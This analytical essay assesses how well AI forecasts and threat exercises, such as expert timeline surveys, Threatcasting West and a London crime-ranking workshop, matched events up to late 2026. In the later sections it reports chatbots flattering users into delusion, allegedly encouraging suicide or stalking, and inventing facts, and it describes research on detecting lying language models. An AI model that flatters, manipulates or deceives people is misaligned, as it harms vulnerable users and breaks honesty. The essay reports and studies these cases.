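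| Task | Even chance by | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | Happened |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2023 | Happened |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | Happened |
| Routinely devise and prove publishable theorems without help | 2066 | Happened in part |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | Still open |
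| Compose and record a song good enough for the US top 40 | 2026 | Still open; AI songs have entered smaller charts |
| Read aloud so well that experts cannot tell it from an actor | 2026 | Happened in part; ordinary listeners are often fooled |
| Handle telephone banking as well as staff | 2022 | Happened in part; AI takes calls, but its quality is disputed |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | Happened |
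| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021 | Still open; robots fold, but slowly |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | Still open |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | 2021 | Still open |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Still open |

The largest error was in mathematics. The Putnam is a famously hard annual contest for undergraduates in North America. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's program solved all 12 problems in the December 2025 contest, eight of them within the exam time. That was about 25 years before the date by which the surveyed experts gave the milestone a 50% chance. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that another system has since solved all 672 problems in a collection based on past Putnam contests and reached the gold-medal standard at the 2026 International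 Mathematical Olympiad.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code, which independent mathematicians checked with several programs. The proof is far harder than anything the survey asked for, but the verdict is only "in part" because the survey also required AI to work autonomously and choose its own theorems. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late on.

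AI reached the essay-writing milestone almost exactly when experts expected. In March 2023, weeks after Levermore's post, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it had earned the top mark in an American high-school history exam that includes essays. Levermore had already listed the survey's only programming task, writing a short sorting program, as a success, and the task now looks trivial. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take experts about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

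Robots did better at running than at housework. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in just over 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. The game milestones are harder to judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a leading StarCraft II professional 5–0, but it did not reliably beat the very best players, and the company moved on to other problems. Some of these games may well be feasible for a laboratory that wanted to try, which would be enough to meet the survey's milestones.

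The ten-year forecasts from respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates came due in mid-2026, so they can now be checked too. Their median probabilities add up to about 13 tasks achieved by then. AI had clearly achieved 14: Levermore's ten, plus essays, translation, the Putnam and the race. But these respondents had given the Putnam a 5% chance and Angry Birds a 90% chance. The respondents who named years instead were overconfident. They gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance of being achieved by mid-2026, and AI has clearly achieved only four.

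### Was the survey too slow?

The survey's forecasts for mathematics were decades too late. Its date for human-level AI is harder to judge because "every task" includes physical work, and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence about when a robot will fold shirts as fast as a shop worker.

Researchers have since moved their forecasts earlier. A 2022 repeat of the survey gave 2060, almost the same as the 2061 in the original paper. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which drew on 2,778 researchers, gave 2047. Forecasts for most of the narrower tasks also moved earlier. The organisers had recruited from more conferences by then, so the change may partly reflect who answered, but a shift of 13 years in one year is probably due more to ChatGPT.

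In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050. The panel used a different definition from the one used in 2023, covering only non-physical work and requiring AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at a limited cost, so the result does not show that experts have become more cautious since then.

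The same panel still underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. Its median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Experts also disagreed widely about mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. AI solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's help about a year later.

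On this evidence, 2056 looks too late for work done at a desk. For physical work it could still be right.

### Forecasts for a single year

Benaich and Hogarth's State of AI forecasts were easier in one way, because they covered only the next twelve months. They recorded three hits, one partial and four misses for 2018, and four hits, one partial and one miss for 2019. With half credit for partials, the combined score is (7 + 0.5 × 2) / 14, or 57%. The score for all 69 forecasts graded so far is also 57%, based on 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

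They scored some of their predictions generously. In 2018 they predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work "due to geopolitical concerns". State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) records a hit, partly because OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2. But OpenAI's stated worry was misuse, such as fake news, rather than rivalry between countries. Counting this as a partial hit lowers the combined score to 54%. Other predictions were easy to get right, such as the one for 2019 that no self-driving car company would exceed 15 million miles. The leader on their list reached 1.45 million.

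The State of AI Report has been better at forecasting companies than governments. It scores its forecasts from 2018 to 2024 at 75% on industry, 44% on hardware and 38% on geopolitics. Its 2018 forecast about Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies counts as a miss in hardware, but it missed by less than a year. In May 2020 the American government changed its export rules to stop Taiwan's TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

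### What bad timing does to a risk exercise

That early forecast was more useful for preparation than its mark suggests. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there about four and a half years later, in late 2024. A government that wanted such a factory ready for the export controls of 2022 would have had to start in about 2018, when the forecast appeared.

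If a defence takes ten years to build, a planner who relied on the survey's even-chance date for the Putnam would have started work in 2041, long after AI had reached that level. That level matters for defence because general-purpose models that reason well enough to win a mathematics contest can also look for flaws in software. Planning from the date at which experts see a 10% chance is safer. For school essays that date was 2018, which would have given teachers four years before ChatGPT, but for the Putnam it was 2031, so this rule would have failed too.

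Forecasts over shorter periods can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the predictions that 421 people made for 2025. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They also correctly predicted that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating. But they underestimated two of the abilities that defenders most need to know about. They expected a score of 62% on a set of professional hacking challenges, and the result was 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did.

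Preparing too early also has drawbacks. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but people may take the next warning less seriously if nothing happens after the first.

Forecasts that get the order of events wrong can also lead people to prepare for the wrong technology. Anyone who ranked threats by the survey's dates would have expected machines to master games and fold laundry decades before they could prove hard theorems. *Malicious Use* made a similar mistake in expecting hackers to build specialised learning systems rather than rent general-purpose language models.

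A defence designed around one technology can quickly stop working. In 2018, researchers at the University at Albany found that they could spot many fake videos because the faces rarely blinked, but forgers soon learned to add blinking. Calling a colleague back on a known number to check a payment request works whether the caller was a human mimic, a cloned voice or a live deepfake, so it does not depend on predicting which will come first.

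## Warning signs named in advance

Planners who don't trust the dates in a forecast can name an event in advance and start preparing when it happens. Threatcasting West relied on this idea more than any other exercise. Its participants listed 78 warning signs, which they called flags, across their 22 stories about 2027. Most of the flags were too general to check or described trends that would have continued anyway, and nobody seems to have been assigned to watch for them.

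### How threatcasting works

*Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018) sets out a four-phase method for imagining many futures and looking for signs of each. To explain why the army might prefer this approach, it quotes the American defence secretary, who told West Point cadets in 2011 that since Vietnam "we have never once gotten it right" in predicting the country's next war.

At the 2017 workshop, participants heard six talks on subjects such as losing control of AI and the decline of secret intelligence work. They then split into groups of three or four and listed a total of 90 points that seemed likely to matter in ten years.

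In the second phase, each group rolled a 20-sided die to choose one point from each talk. Without the dice, people tend to pick points that fit what they already expect. Each group then used its points to invent a person living in 2027, with a home, a job and a family, and described something going wrong in that person's life. Finally, it went through the same events from the adversary's side, asking what the adversary would need and what obstacles it might face.

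In the third phase, the groups worked backwards from 2027 to the present, looking for "gates" and "flags". A gate is an action that defenders could take to prevent the harm, limit it or recover from it. A flag is an event that defenders cannot control and that has lasting consequences. The groups also listed what should happen in the next four years and in the four years after that.

Finally, four researchers studied the worksheets separately for 30 days, so that no forceful colleague could sway the others. They then met for a day to agree on the main themes and spent another 60 days researching and writing the report.

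The groups had only one to two hours for each story and came to the flags near the end, which may explain some of the weaker ones. One group's flag was "Continued technology and AI development". The next day, the same group wrote about a Chinese officer plotting against the United States and listed the things its villain could not control.

### The AI doctors in Nigeria

One group's story shows how the method was supposed to work. In the worksheet, Harmony, a cashier in Lagos with a sick newborn, can't afford a human doctor, so she sends pictures and samples to an AI doctor supplied by a charity-backed startup. The startup means well, but it trained the system on European patients. The system diagnoses a genetic disease and misses the pollution from a local electronic-waste industry. The treatment makes the baby worse. Nobody finds the flaw until an aid worker notices that many children in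 one area are dying despite having access to the AI doctor.

In the main text of their report, Johnson and colleagues retell the story without the European data or the pollution. They say only that the AI doctors have "a flaw", so a reader would not know what to look for.

The group listed four warning signs. The first was the success of AI doctors in rich countries, which has happened in part, since AI now helps read breast scans and does well on difficult published cases. The second was massive venture capital investment in AI doctors for poor countries. The closest recent example is a $50 million programme for African clinics that OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced in January 2026, but that is mostly philanthropy. The third was that Nigeria would have fewer than 0.5 doctors per thousand people. It had only about 0.4 in 2017, so this sign was already present. The fourth was that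 AI doctors would become more cost-effective than human ones. AI advice is cheaper, but nobody has shown that it can replace a doctor in a place like Lagos.

No public case matches Harmony's. The best evidence from Africa so far is encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan company, reported on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI system checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those who did not. This resembles one of the group's remedies, training physician assistants to work alongside AI doctors.

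A similar flaw did go unnoticed in the United States. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a program for choosing patients who needed extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. It used past spending as a measure of need, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers found the problem by comparing the program's scores with the patients' health. None of the four flags would have prompted that comparison.

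All four warning signs would also have appeared in a future where AI doctors saved thousands of Nigerian children. A better warning sign would have been a health service adopting a diagnostic system that nobody had tested on local patients.

### What makes a warning sign useful

A good sign is much more likely to appear if the harm is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a planner thinks a story has a 5% chance of coming true. If a flag is 90% likely to appear either way, seeing it leaves the chance at 5%. If the flag is 60% likely when the story is coming and only 10% likely otherwise, seeing it raises the chance to 24%:

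(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

A warning sign has to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether it has appeared, and early enough to leave time to act.

A flag has to be a large, irreversible event that no defender controls. People asked to name such events will tend to name broad trends, which are likely in almost any future, so a flag that came true is weak evidence of foresight.

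No published study has scored the warning signs, so the verdicts on the ten below are our own judgements. When the harm in a story has not happened, the fourth column gives the nearest real event, if there is one.

| Flag | Story | Did it appear? | Before the harm? | Does it separate futures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doctors succeed in rich countries | Nigeria | Happened in part | No matching harm yet | No |
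| Venture capital pours into AI doctors for poor countries | Nigeria | Still open; mostly philanthropy so far | No matching harm yet | No |
| Nigeria has fewer than 0.5 doctors per thousand people | Nigeria | Already true in 2017 | No matching harm yet | No |
| Doctors struggle to get malpractice insurance without a certified AI | A hacked medical AI in Taiwan | Still open; no sign of it | No matching harm yet | Yes, it would show heavy dependence on AI |
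| Somebody invents a lie detector for AI | A hacked medical AI in Taiwan | Happened in part, 2023; works in experiments | No matching harm yet | Yes, but it points to a safer future |
| Governments use cryptocurrency as a reserve | Hackers empty a currency exchange | Happened, 2021 | No; state hackers were robbing exchanges by early 2017 | Yes, the story needs it |
| Cloud companies sell AI on demand | A blackmailed programmer in London | Happened; simple services by 2016, language models in 2020 | Yes, five years before an extortion campaign that used Claude | No |
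| Biometric logins create databases worth stealing | A blackmailed programmer in London | Happened in part; many phones keep the data on the device | No; hackers stole 5.6 million fingerprints from the American government by 2015 | No |
| Insecure voice devices spread through homes | A blackmailed programmer in London | Happened; under way in 2017 | No; a toy company exposed two million voice messages by February 2017 | No |
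| Con artists use AI | A student in New Mexico choosing a degree | Happened; a cloned voice fooled a British company in 2019 | No; the flag is itself a harm | No |

The cryptocurrency flag is the best of the ten. In the story, several small European countries use a private exchange as their central bank, and hackers hired by the French government empty it. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in September 2021 and began buying it for the treasury, and the United States created a bitcoin reserve in March 2025. Anyone can check whether a government has taken such a step, and most have not. The flag also suggests a precaution, keeping the coins where hackers cannot reach them. El Salvador said in 2024 that it had moved much of its bitcoin to offline storage.

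But even this warning sign was named after a milder form of the harm had begun. A United Nations panel reported in 2019 that North Korean hackers had been stealing from South Korean exchanges since early 2017, before the workshop. The FBI said North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. These thefts did not threaten a country's reserves, and the hackers did not need AI.

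The warning sign about cloud companies gave far more notice but was less distinctive, because ordinary businesses also wanted to rent AI and the sign would have appeared even in a peaceful future. The group expected rented AI to make attacks easier for people who could not build their own systems, and it did. The sign helped defenders know where to look, since a company that rents out a model can watch for misuse.

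One group thought people might catch a lying AI with techniques from human intelligence work, such as interrogation. A lie detector published in 2023 came surprisingly close to this idea. After a suspected lie, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues asked language models a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to it. A simple program could often detect from the answers whether the model had been lying.

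### The weapons factory

Johnson and colleagues saw the problem of false alarms most clearly in the story about an AI weapons factory. Intelligence agencies know to look for the plutonium, centrifuges and physicists that a nuclear weapons programme needs, but an AI weapons factory needs programmers and computers, as do games studios and financial trading companies. They wrote that nobody had listed or tracked specific indicators, and that innocent entrepreneurs could look like enemies.

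The group behind the story had named three warning signs: commercial incentives to develop AI, private companies as capable as nations, and a host country with plenty of money but little technology or regional influence. The commercial incentives already existed in 2017, and several small, rich countries had fit the third description for decades.

Something like the story was also happening before it was written. In January 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence staff had worked for years on a hacking programme in the United Arab Emirates, with targets that included activists and rival governments. New recruits were first told, falsely, that the work was purely defensive. One of them, Lori Stroud, said she later discovered that the programme was also spying on Americans. The programme did not depend on AI, but as in the story, a rich state hired American experts and hid the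 purpose of their work. The job advertisements might have been a better warning than any of the three flags.

Johnson and colleagues also suggested that governments consider registering the computer hardware needed for AI. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies to report very large computing clusters, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a register would show who could train a powerful model, but not what they meant to build.

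### Signals from outside the workshop

The other exercises relied on signs that had already appeared. The most useful came from experiments that measured something.

In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven programs attacked each other's software and repaired their own without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then played against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. This result was consistent with programs catching up with people soon or staying behind for decades, because a single contest doesn't show how fast programs are improving. The Arizona contributors expected them to catch up soon, and AI models did break into a defended test network ten years later. A new DARPA competition in 2024 and 2025 gave a much clearer warning, because the share of planted flaws that the programs found rose from 37% to 77% in a year.

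The second experiment also took place in 2016. John Seymour and Philip Tully, of the security company ZeroFOX, built a program that read people's Twitter posts and wrote each of them a tailored message with a link. In a trial against a Forbes journalist doing the same job by hand, the results were:

| | Messages sent | People who clicked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 819 | 275 | 34% |
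| Journalist | 129 | 49 | 38% |

The program was slightly less persuasive but caught more than five times as many people. This was a small-scale test of the argument that Brundage and colleagues later made about phishing. It was a good warning sign because it could easily have given less reason to worry, if hardly anyone had clicked on the program's messages. Criminals did not clearly adopt the method until language models became widely available several years later, so defenders had plenty of time.

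The survey at the Black Hat security conference in 2017 was a much weaker signal. Cylance, which ran it, sold AI-based security software and so had an interest in the answer. The 62% of respondents who expected AI attacks within twelve months seem to have been wrong, although an attack could have happened without anyone detecting it. The British voice-cloning fraud, one of the first publicly reported cases, came in 2019. A survey like this measures how worried people are, and they might have been just as worried if the attacks had never come.

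The last warning sign came in February 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. While the London delegates were meeting, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that it held back for fear of misuse. The delegates later put AI-written fake news among their six most serious threats, and the announcement may have influenced them. Most of the news coverage was also about fake news, but the more important result was that GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise articles and translate a little, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. That result would have been unlikely if AI had kept advancing through separate, specialised programs, as the AI100 panel expected.

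### Who was watching

The Threatcasting West worksheets had a column headed "Who is the responsible party?", but the groups generally used it for whoever would cause or control the flag. For corruption in Mexico, one group wrote "The other state". Other entries were "Society" or "Everyone", and the groups left about one in six blank. None of the 22 worksheets names a person or an office to watch for the flags and warn others.

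Vanatta and Johnson suggested checking later whether the earliest flags had appeared on time and, if not, why. They also proposed a tool that would search the internet for flags automatically. Nolan Hedglin, a West Point cadet who had taken part in the workshop, began turning one imagined future into a computer simulation for his thesis. None of this seems to have led to a public check of the 2017 flags.

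The stories circulated more widely than the flags, which stayed in an appendix of raw notes. The organisers turned the threat of AI surveillance and coercion into a short graphic novella for military leaders who would not read a technical report. *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* (Johnson and Vanatta, 2017) opens with the story of the blackmailed programmer on the London train. One of the stories that proved most accurate, about a Chinese student whose government follows her to Oregon, has no flags because the group left that part of its worksheet empty.

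## Harms that were left out or ranked low

Planners can only watch for harms that somebody has listed and taken seriously. The experts at the 2019 London workshop ranked crimes against each other, putting fake reviews and AI-assisted stalking near the bottom and attacks with driverless cars near the top. That ranking looks wrong so far. Chatbots that deepen a user's despair and data centres that strain power grids were among the harms that hardly came up in any of the seven exercises.

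### How the London delegates ranked crimes

The delegates split into six groups with mixed backgrounds. The organisers briefed them on a theme, such as fake content, and suggested possible crimes, and the groups could add their own. Each group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and placed them on four grids to rate how harmful, profitable, achievable and hard to defeat each crime would be. "Profit" covered any criminal aim, including terror or damage to somebody's reputation.

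Each grid had 16 squares in seven columns that held one, two, three, four, three, two and one notes, so a group could put only one crime at each extreme. This method, called Q-sorting, is quicker than ranking every crime in order, but the marks are relative. A low mark for harm means only that a group thought the crime less harmful than the others on the grid.

The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and rescaled them so that each measure had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated:

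severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

"Defeatability" is a confusing name, because a high score means a crime is hard to defeat. The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second for how bad it would be. Since the formula takes the smaller sum, a crime needs high scores on both to rank near the top.

Suppose a crime against one person scores +1.5 for achievability, +1.0 for defeatability, −1.5 for harm and −0.5 for profit. The first two scores add up to 2.5 and the last two to −2.0, so its severity is the lower sum, −2.0. Making the crime easier to commit would not change the result. But if the delegates had scored its harm at +1.5, the second sum and the severity would both have been +1.0, so in this example the judgement about harm alone decides whether the crime looks trivial or serious.

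The organisers report 18 rated categories but describe 20 crimes: six of high concern, eight of medium and six of low. Greatrix also counts 20 in *AI enabled future crime*, a summary for the Police Foundation. The difference may come from how the organisers merged similar crimes, such as drone swarms and autonomous attack drones. The organisers had too little data to analyse how much the groups disagreed, and they considered the ranking only a rough guide.

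### The ranking against events

The table sorts the 20 crimes by what had happened by December 2026. "Common" means there are many cases, not that most crimes of that kind involve AI. These placements are judgements. The delegates were looking ahead to about 2034.

| Concern in 2019 | Common | Some cases | No clear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Impersonation; tailored phishing; AI-written fake news | Large-scale blackmail; disruption of AI-controlled systems | Driverless vehicles as weapons |
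| Medium | Learning-based cyberattacks; fraudulent AI products | Data poisoning; tricking face recognition; attack drones | Criminals with military robots; "online eviction" from essential services; market crashes caused by trading programs |
| Low | Fake reviews; exploiting biased algorithms | Stalking; forgery | Burglar robots; evading police AI |

Three of the six gravest crimes became common, compared with four of the other 14. That is only slightly better than chance would produce on average. Six crimes picked at random from the 20 would include at least three of the seven common ones about a third of the time. The delegates were ranking concern rather than likelihood, so this comparison tests only part of what they were trying to do.

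The delegates' worst errors were about achievability. They thought terrorists could quite easily use driverless cars, but were less sure that criminals could build software that probes many networks at once. Because the formula takes the smaller sum, such doubts could keep cyberattacks in the middle group even though the delegates considered them harmful and profitable.

They also wrongly thought fake news would be hard to profit from. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found more than 1,200 sites publishing mostly AI-written news, and many such sites carry advertising.

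Disruption of AI-controlled systems has been much cruder than the delegates imagined. In 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The worst gridlock came in December 2025, when a power cut, not an attack, left Waymo cars stuck at dead traffic lights across the city.

Blackmail is harder to judge. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, helps run Report Remove, which lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* says that reports of sexual blackmail to the service have already passed the total for 2025, and that 95% involve boys. These figures include blackmail with and without AI. The FBI warned in 2023 that blackmailers were turning innocent photographs into sexual ones, so some of the cases probably involve AI.

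Fraudulent AI products, which the delegates called "snake oil", should have been ranked higher. The delegates saw that almost anyone could sell them, but thought buyers could protect themselves by checking. Even professional investors apparently did not check well enough before putting more than $40 million into Nate, a shopping app whose founder American prosecutors charged in April 2025. The prosecutors alleged that the app's "AI" was mostly workers in the Philippines completing purchases by hand.

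The Transparency Company, which sells tools for detecting fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of American home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million of them, about 3%. Detection software makes mistakes, but even half that number would make this one of the most common crimes on the list. The delegates may still have been right that each campaign does little damage.

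### Why stalking ranked low

According to the organisers, the delegates considered stalking extremely damaging but gave it a low score for harm because each crime targets one person. Greatrix gives the same reason, that stalking ["could not operate at scale"]. The organisers based such explanations on their own impressions, so individual delegates may have had other reasons.

"Scale" here can mean how many victims a single act has or how easily people can repeat it. Burglar robots are limited in both senses. A thief would have to deliver each robot to one house and get it through the letterbox, and the owner could stop it with a wire cage. The delegates ranked burglar robots low, and no wave of such burglaries has followed.

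Stalking also has one victim at a time, but software makes it easier to repeat. In 2025 a Massachusetts man pleaded guilty to cyberstalking. Among other things, he had set up chatbots that posed as a university professor and invited strangers to her home. In December 2025 prosecutors charged another American with stalking more than ten women and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. These cases show that AI can help a stalker, but not how common this is.

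The organisers had recognised the second kind of scale, in which many people use the same technique, and wrote that criminals can share, repeat and sell digital techniques. Blackmail also targets individuals, but the delegates ranked it high overall because a program could threaten many people at once. They seem to have noticed scale when one criminal could harm many people, but not when thousands of people could each harm somebody they knew.

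### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are a better test of this reasoning than stalking is. A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic naked image within seconds. Using the app takes no special skill, and photographs of most people are already online.

Deepfake pornography was already a known risk in 2019. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted fake pornography of actresses in 2017. Seven months after the London workshop, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. The delegates discussed fake videos of public figures and fake evidence for blackmail, but did not give sexual images of private people their own category.

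Children are now among the main victims of sexual deepfakes. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that pictures of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* reports that hundreds of British under-18s who asked for help with sexual images of themselves said the images were fake or manipulated. The second figure is much smaller because it counts only children who sought help from one service.

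Schools have to deal with many of the cases. In *ИИ стал новым школьным оружием. 71% дипфейков связаны с сексуальным контентом*, Antipov (2026) relays a Cybernews report that links 71% of deepfakes in schools to sexual content. Banerji (2026) reports in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* that teachers are targets too and that many educators know little about the risk. Salaam (2026) argues in *The rise of nudification apps* that schools need to be ready to respond.

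The most dramatic figure comes from Life.ru's *От обычного снимка до шантажа* (2026), which cites The Guardian and the British research institute Childlight. It says that reports of child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI rose by more than 8,400% in two years, to about 85 times the earlier number. A percentage this large usually means that the starting number was small, and reports can also rise because companies search harder. In 2025, most of the AI-related reports that reached America's national clearing house came from Amazon, which had been scanning data for training its models.

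Still, this evidence contradicts the delegates' argument about scale. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images on the social network X in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. The group extrapolated from a sample and included pictures of people in revealing clothes, so many of the images were less extreme than nudification. But a large number of users produced them with a popular product, without needing a criminal organisation.

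### Testing for omissions

A harm counts as an omission only if it became serious and none of the seven exercises described it. Checking this means searching for descriptions of the harm, not just for related words. The Arizona handout, for example, mentions the power grid, but only as something an enemy might attack.

The search covered the London ranking, the Arizona handout, the main Threatcasting West report, the threats listed in *Malicious Use*, and the dated predictions in the survey and the State of AI lists. For AI100, it covered the overview and the chapters on home robots, healthcare, public safety, employment and entertainment. If material outside the search, such as Threatcasting West's raw notes, mentions a harm in passing, that harm would be a near miss rather than an omission.

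| Harm since 2022 | Closest passage | Important difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of private people | Arizona: fake content destroys reputations and enables blackmail | No mention of sexual images | Near miss |
| Chatbots linked to suicide or delusion | Threatcasting West: a student dies by suicide, perhaps after AI manipulation | A government is behind it | Omission |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | AI100: entertainment reduces human contact | The concern is about screens and games | Near miss |
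| Invented facts in court filings and advice | Threatcasting West: people trust wrong answers | Errors come from hacking or poor data | Near miss |
| Strain on power grids, and local opposition | Arizona and London: attacks on electricity supplies | AI's own demand for electricity is missing | Omission |

Given each group's aims, only AI100, Arizona and Threatcasting West might reasonably have described the harms that involved no attacker. Brundage and colleagues left out unintended harm and noted that it had so far received more attention than malicious use.

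### People who confide in chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no court decided what had caused her son's death.

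OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure whether ChatGPT harmed them. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will reach many people in distress, and it may help some of them. Because so many people are involved, a great deal depends on how the chatbot responds.

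Other users have developed false beliefs. In May 2025 a Canadian man spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users and reinforce their negative emotions. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as whether people liked an answer. Most people find flattery merely annoying, but it can be dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality.

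Johnson and colleagues came closest to this in their story about a Chinese student in Oregon. Her younger sister pulls away from the family and takes her own life, and the student wonders whether the government's AI drove her sister to it. They also imagined an enemy hacking Siri or Alexa to nudge the behaviour of millions of people. In both cases the manipulation is deliberate. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel imagined helpful home systems for elderly people that would notice changes in mood and alert their carers. OpenAI added a similar alert for parents of teenagers in September 2025, after the Raine family sued the company.

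Dependence was easier to foresee, and the panel had most of what it needed to predict it. It worried that entertainment was reducing contact between people, and observed that children often seemed happier at home with their devices than outside with friends. On the next page it predicted that people would talk to entertainment systems that would develop "emotion, empathy", but it presented this as an attractive feature and did not connect it with the earlier worry. It could also have studied Xiaoice, a chatbot designed for emotional conversation that Microsoft had been running in China since 2014.

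Tech Policy Press's *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* cites a survey in which nearly three in four teenagers said they used chatbots as companions. That figure may overstate regular use. In a similar survey by Common Sense Media in 2025, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, but only 52% used one at least a few times a month.

People can use a companion chatbot without depending on it. In a four-week trial of 981 people that OpenAI and MIT published in 2025, the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

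### Invented facts

Language models learn to produce plausible text, and when they lack a fact they often invent a plausible one. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that common tests make this worse, because a model can sometimes score a point by guessing but never by answering "I don't know."

The best-known early victim was a New York lawyer who used ChatGPT for research and submitted a brief citing six nonexistent cases. In June 2023 a judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. Chatbots have also given customers bad advice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot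 said.

Johnson and colleagues saw half of this problem clearly. They wrote that many people assume an answer from Siri must be true, and advised readers not to "trust blindly". Two of their stories concern wrong medical advice. In one, set in Taiwan, a village doctor notices that her AI has recommended the wrong drug and wonders who is behind it.

In real cases, usually nobody is behind it. Johnson and colleagues also feared that people might permanently lose trust in a technology if an enemy disrupted it. Chatbots have made errors in public for years, yet people use them more than ever, so excessive trust has been the more lasting problem.

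### Electricity and neighbours

Several passages in the exercises refer to electricity, but none mentions how much AI itself might need. The Origins Project handout lists large parts of the American power grid among possible targets for AI-assisted attack, the London delegates imagined widespread power failures, and in the weapons-factory story the researchers believe that their AI will manage the world's energy.

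American data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which expected between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. These figures include ordinary computing, but AI accounts for much of the growth. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts more than it needed, and its operators had to cut generation quickly to keep it stable. This was an accident rather than an attack, and the data centres' protective equipment had worked as designed.

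Residents object to noise, water use and higher bills, and by 2026 their opposition had become an election issue. The exercises can be partly excused for not foreseeing the growth in data centres' electricity use, because energy specialists did not foresee it either. In 2016 the same laboratory reported that this use had almost stopped growing because equipment had become more efficient. It expected data centres to use about 73 billion kilowatt-hours in 2020, but they used about 176 billion in 2023.

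### What the omissions have in common

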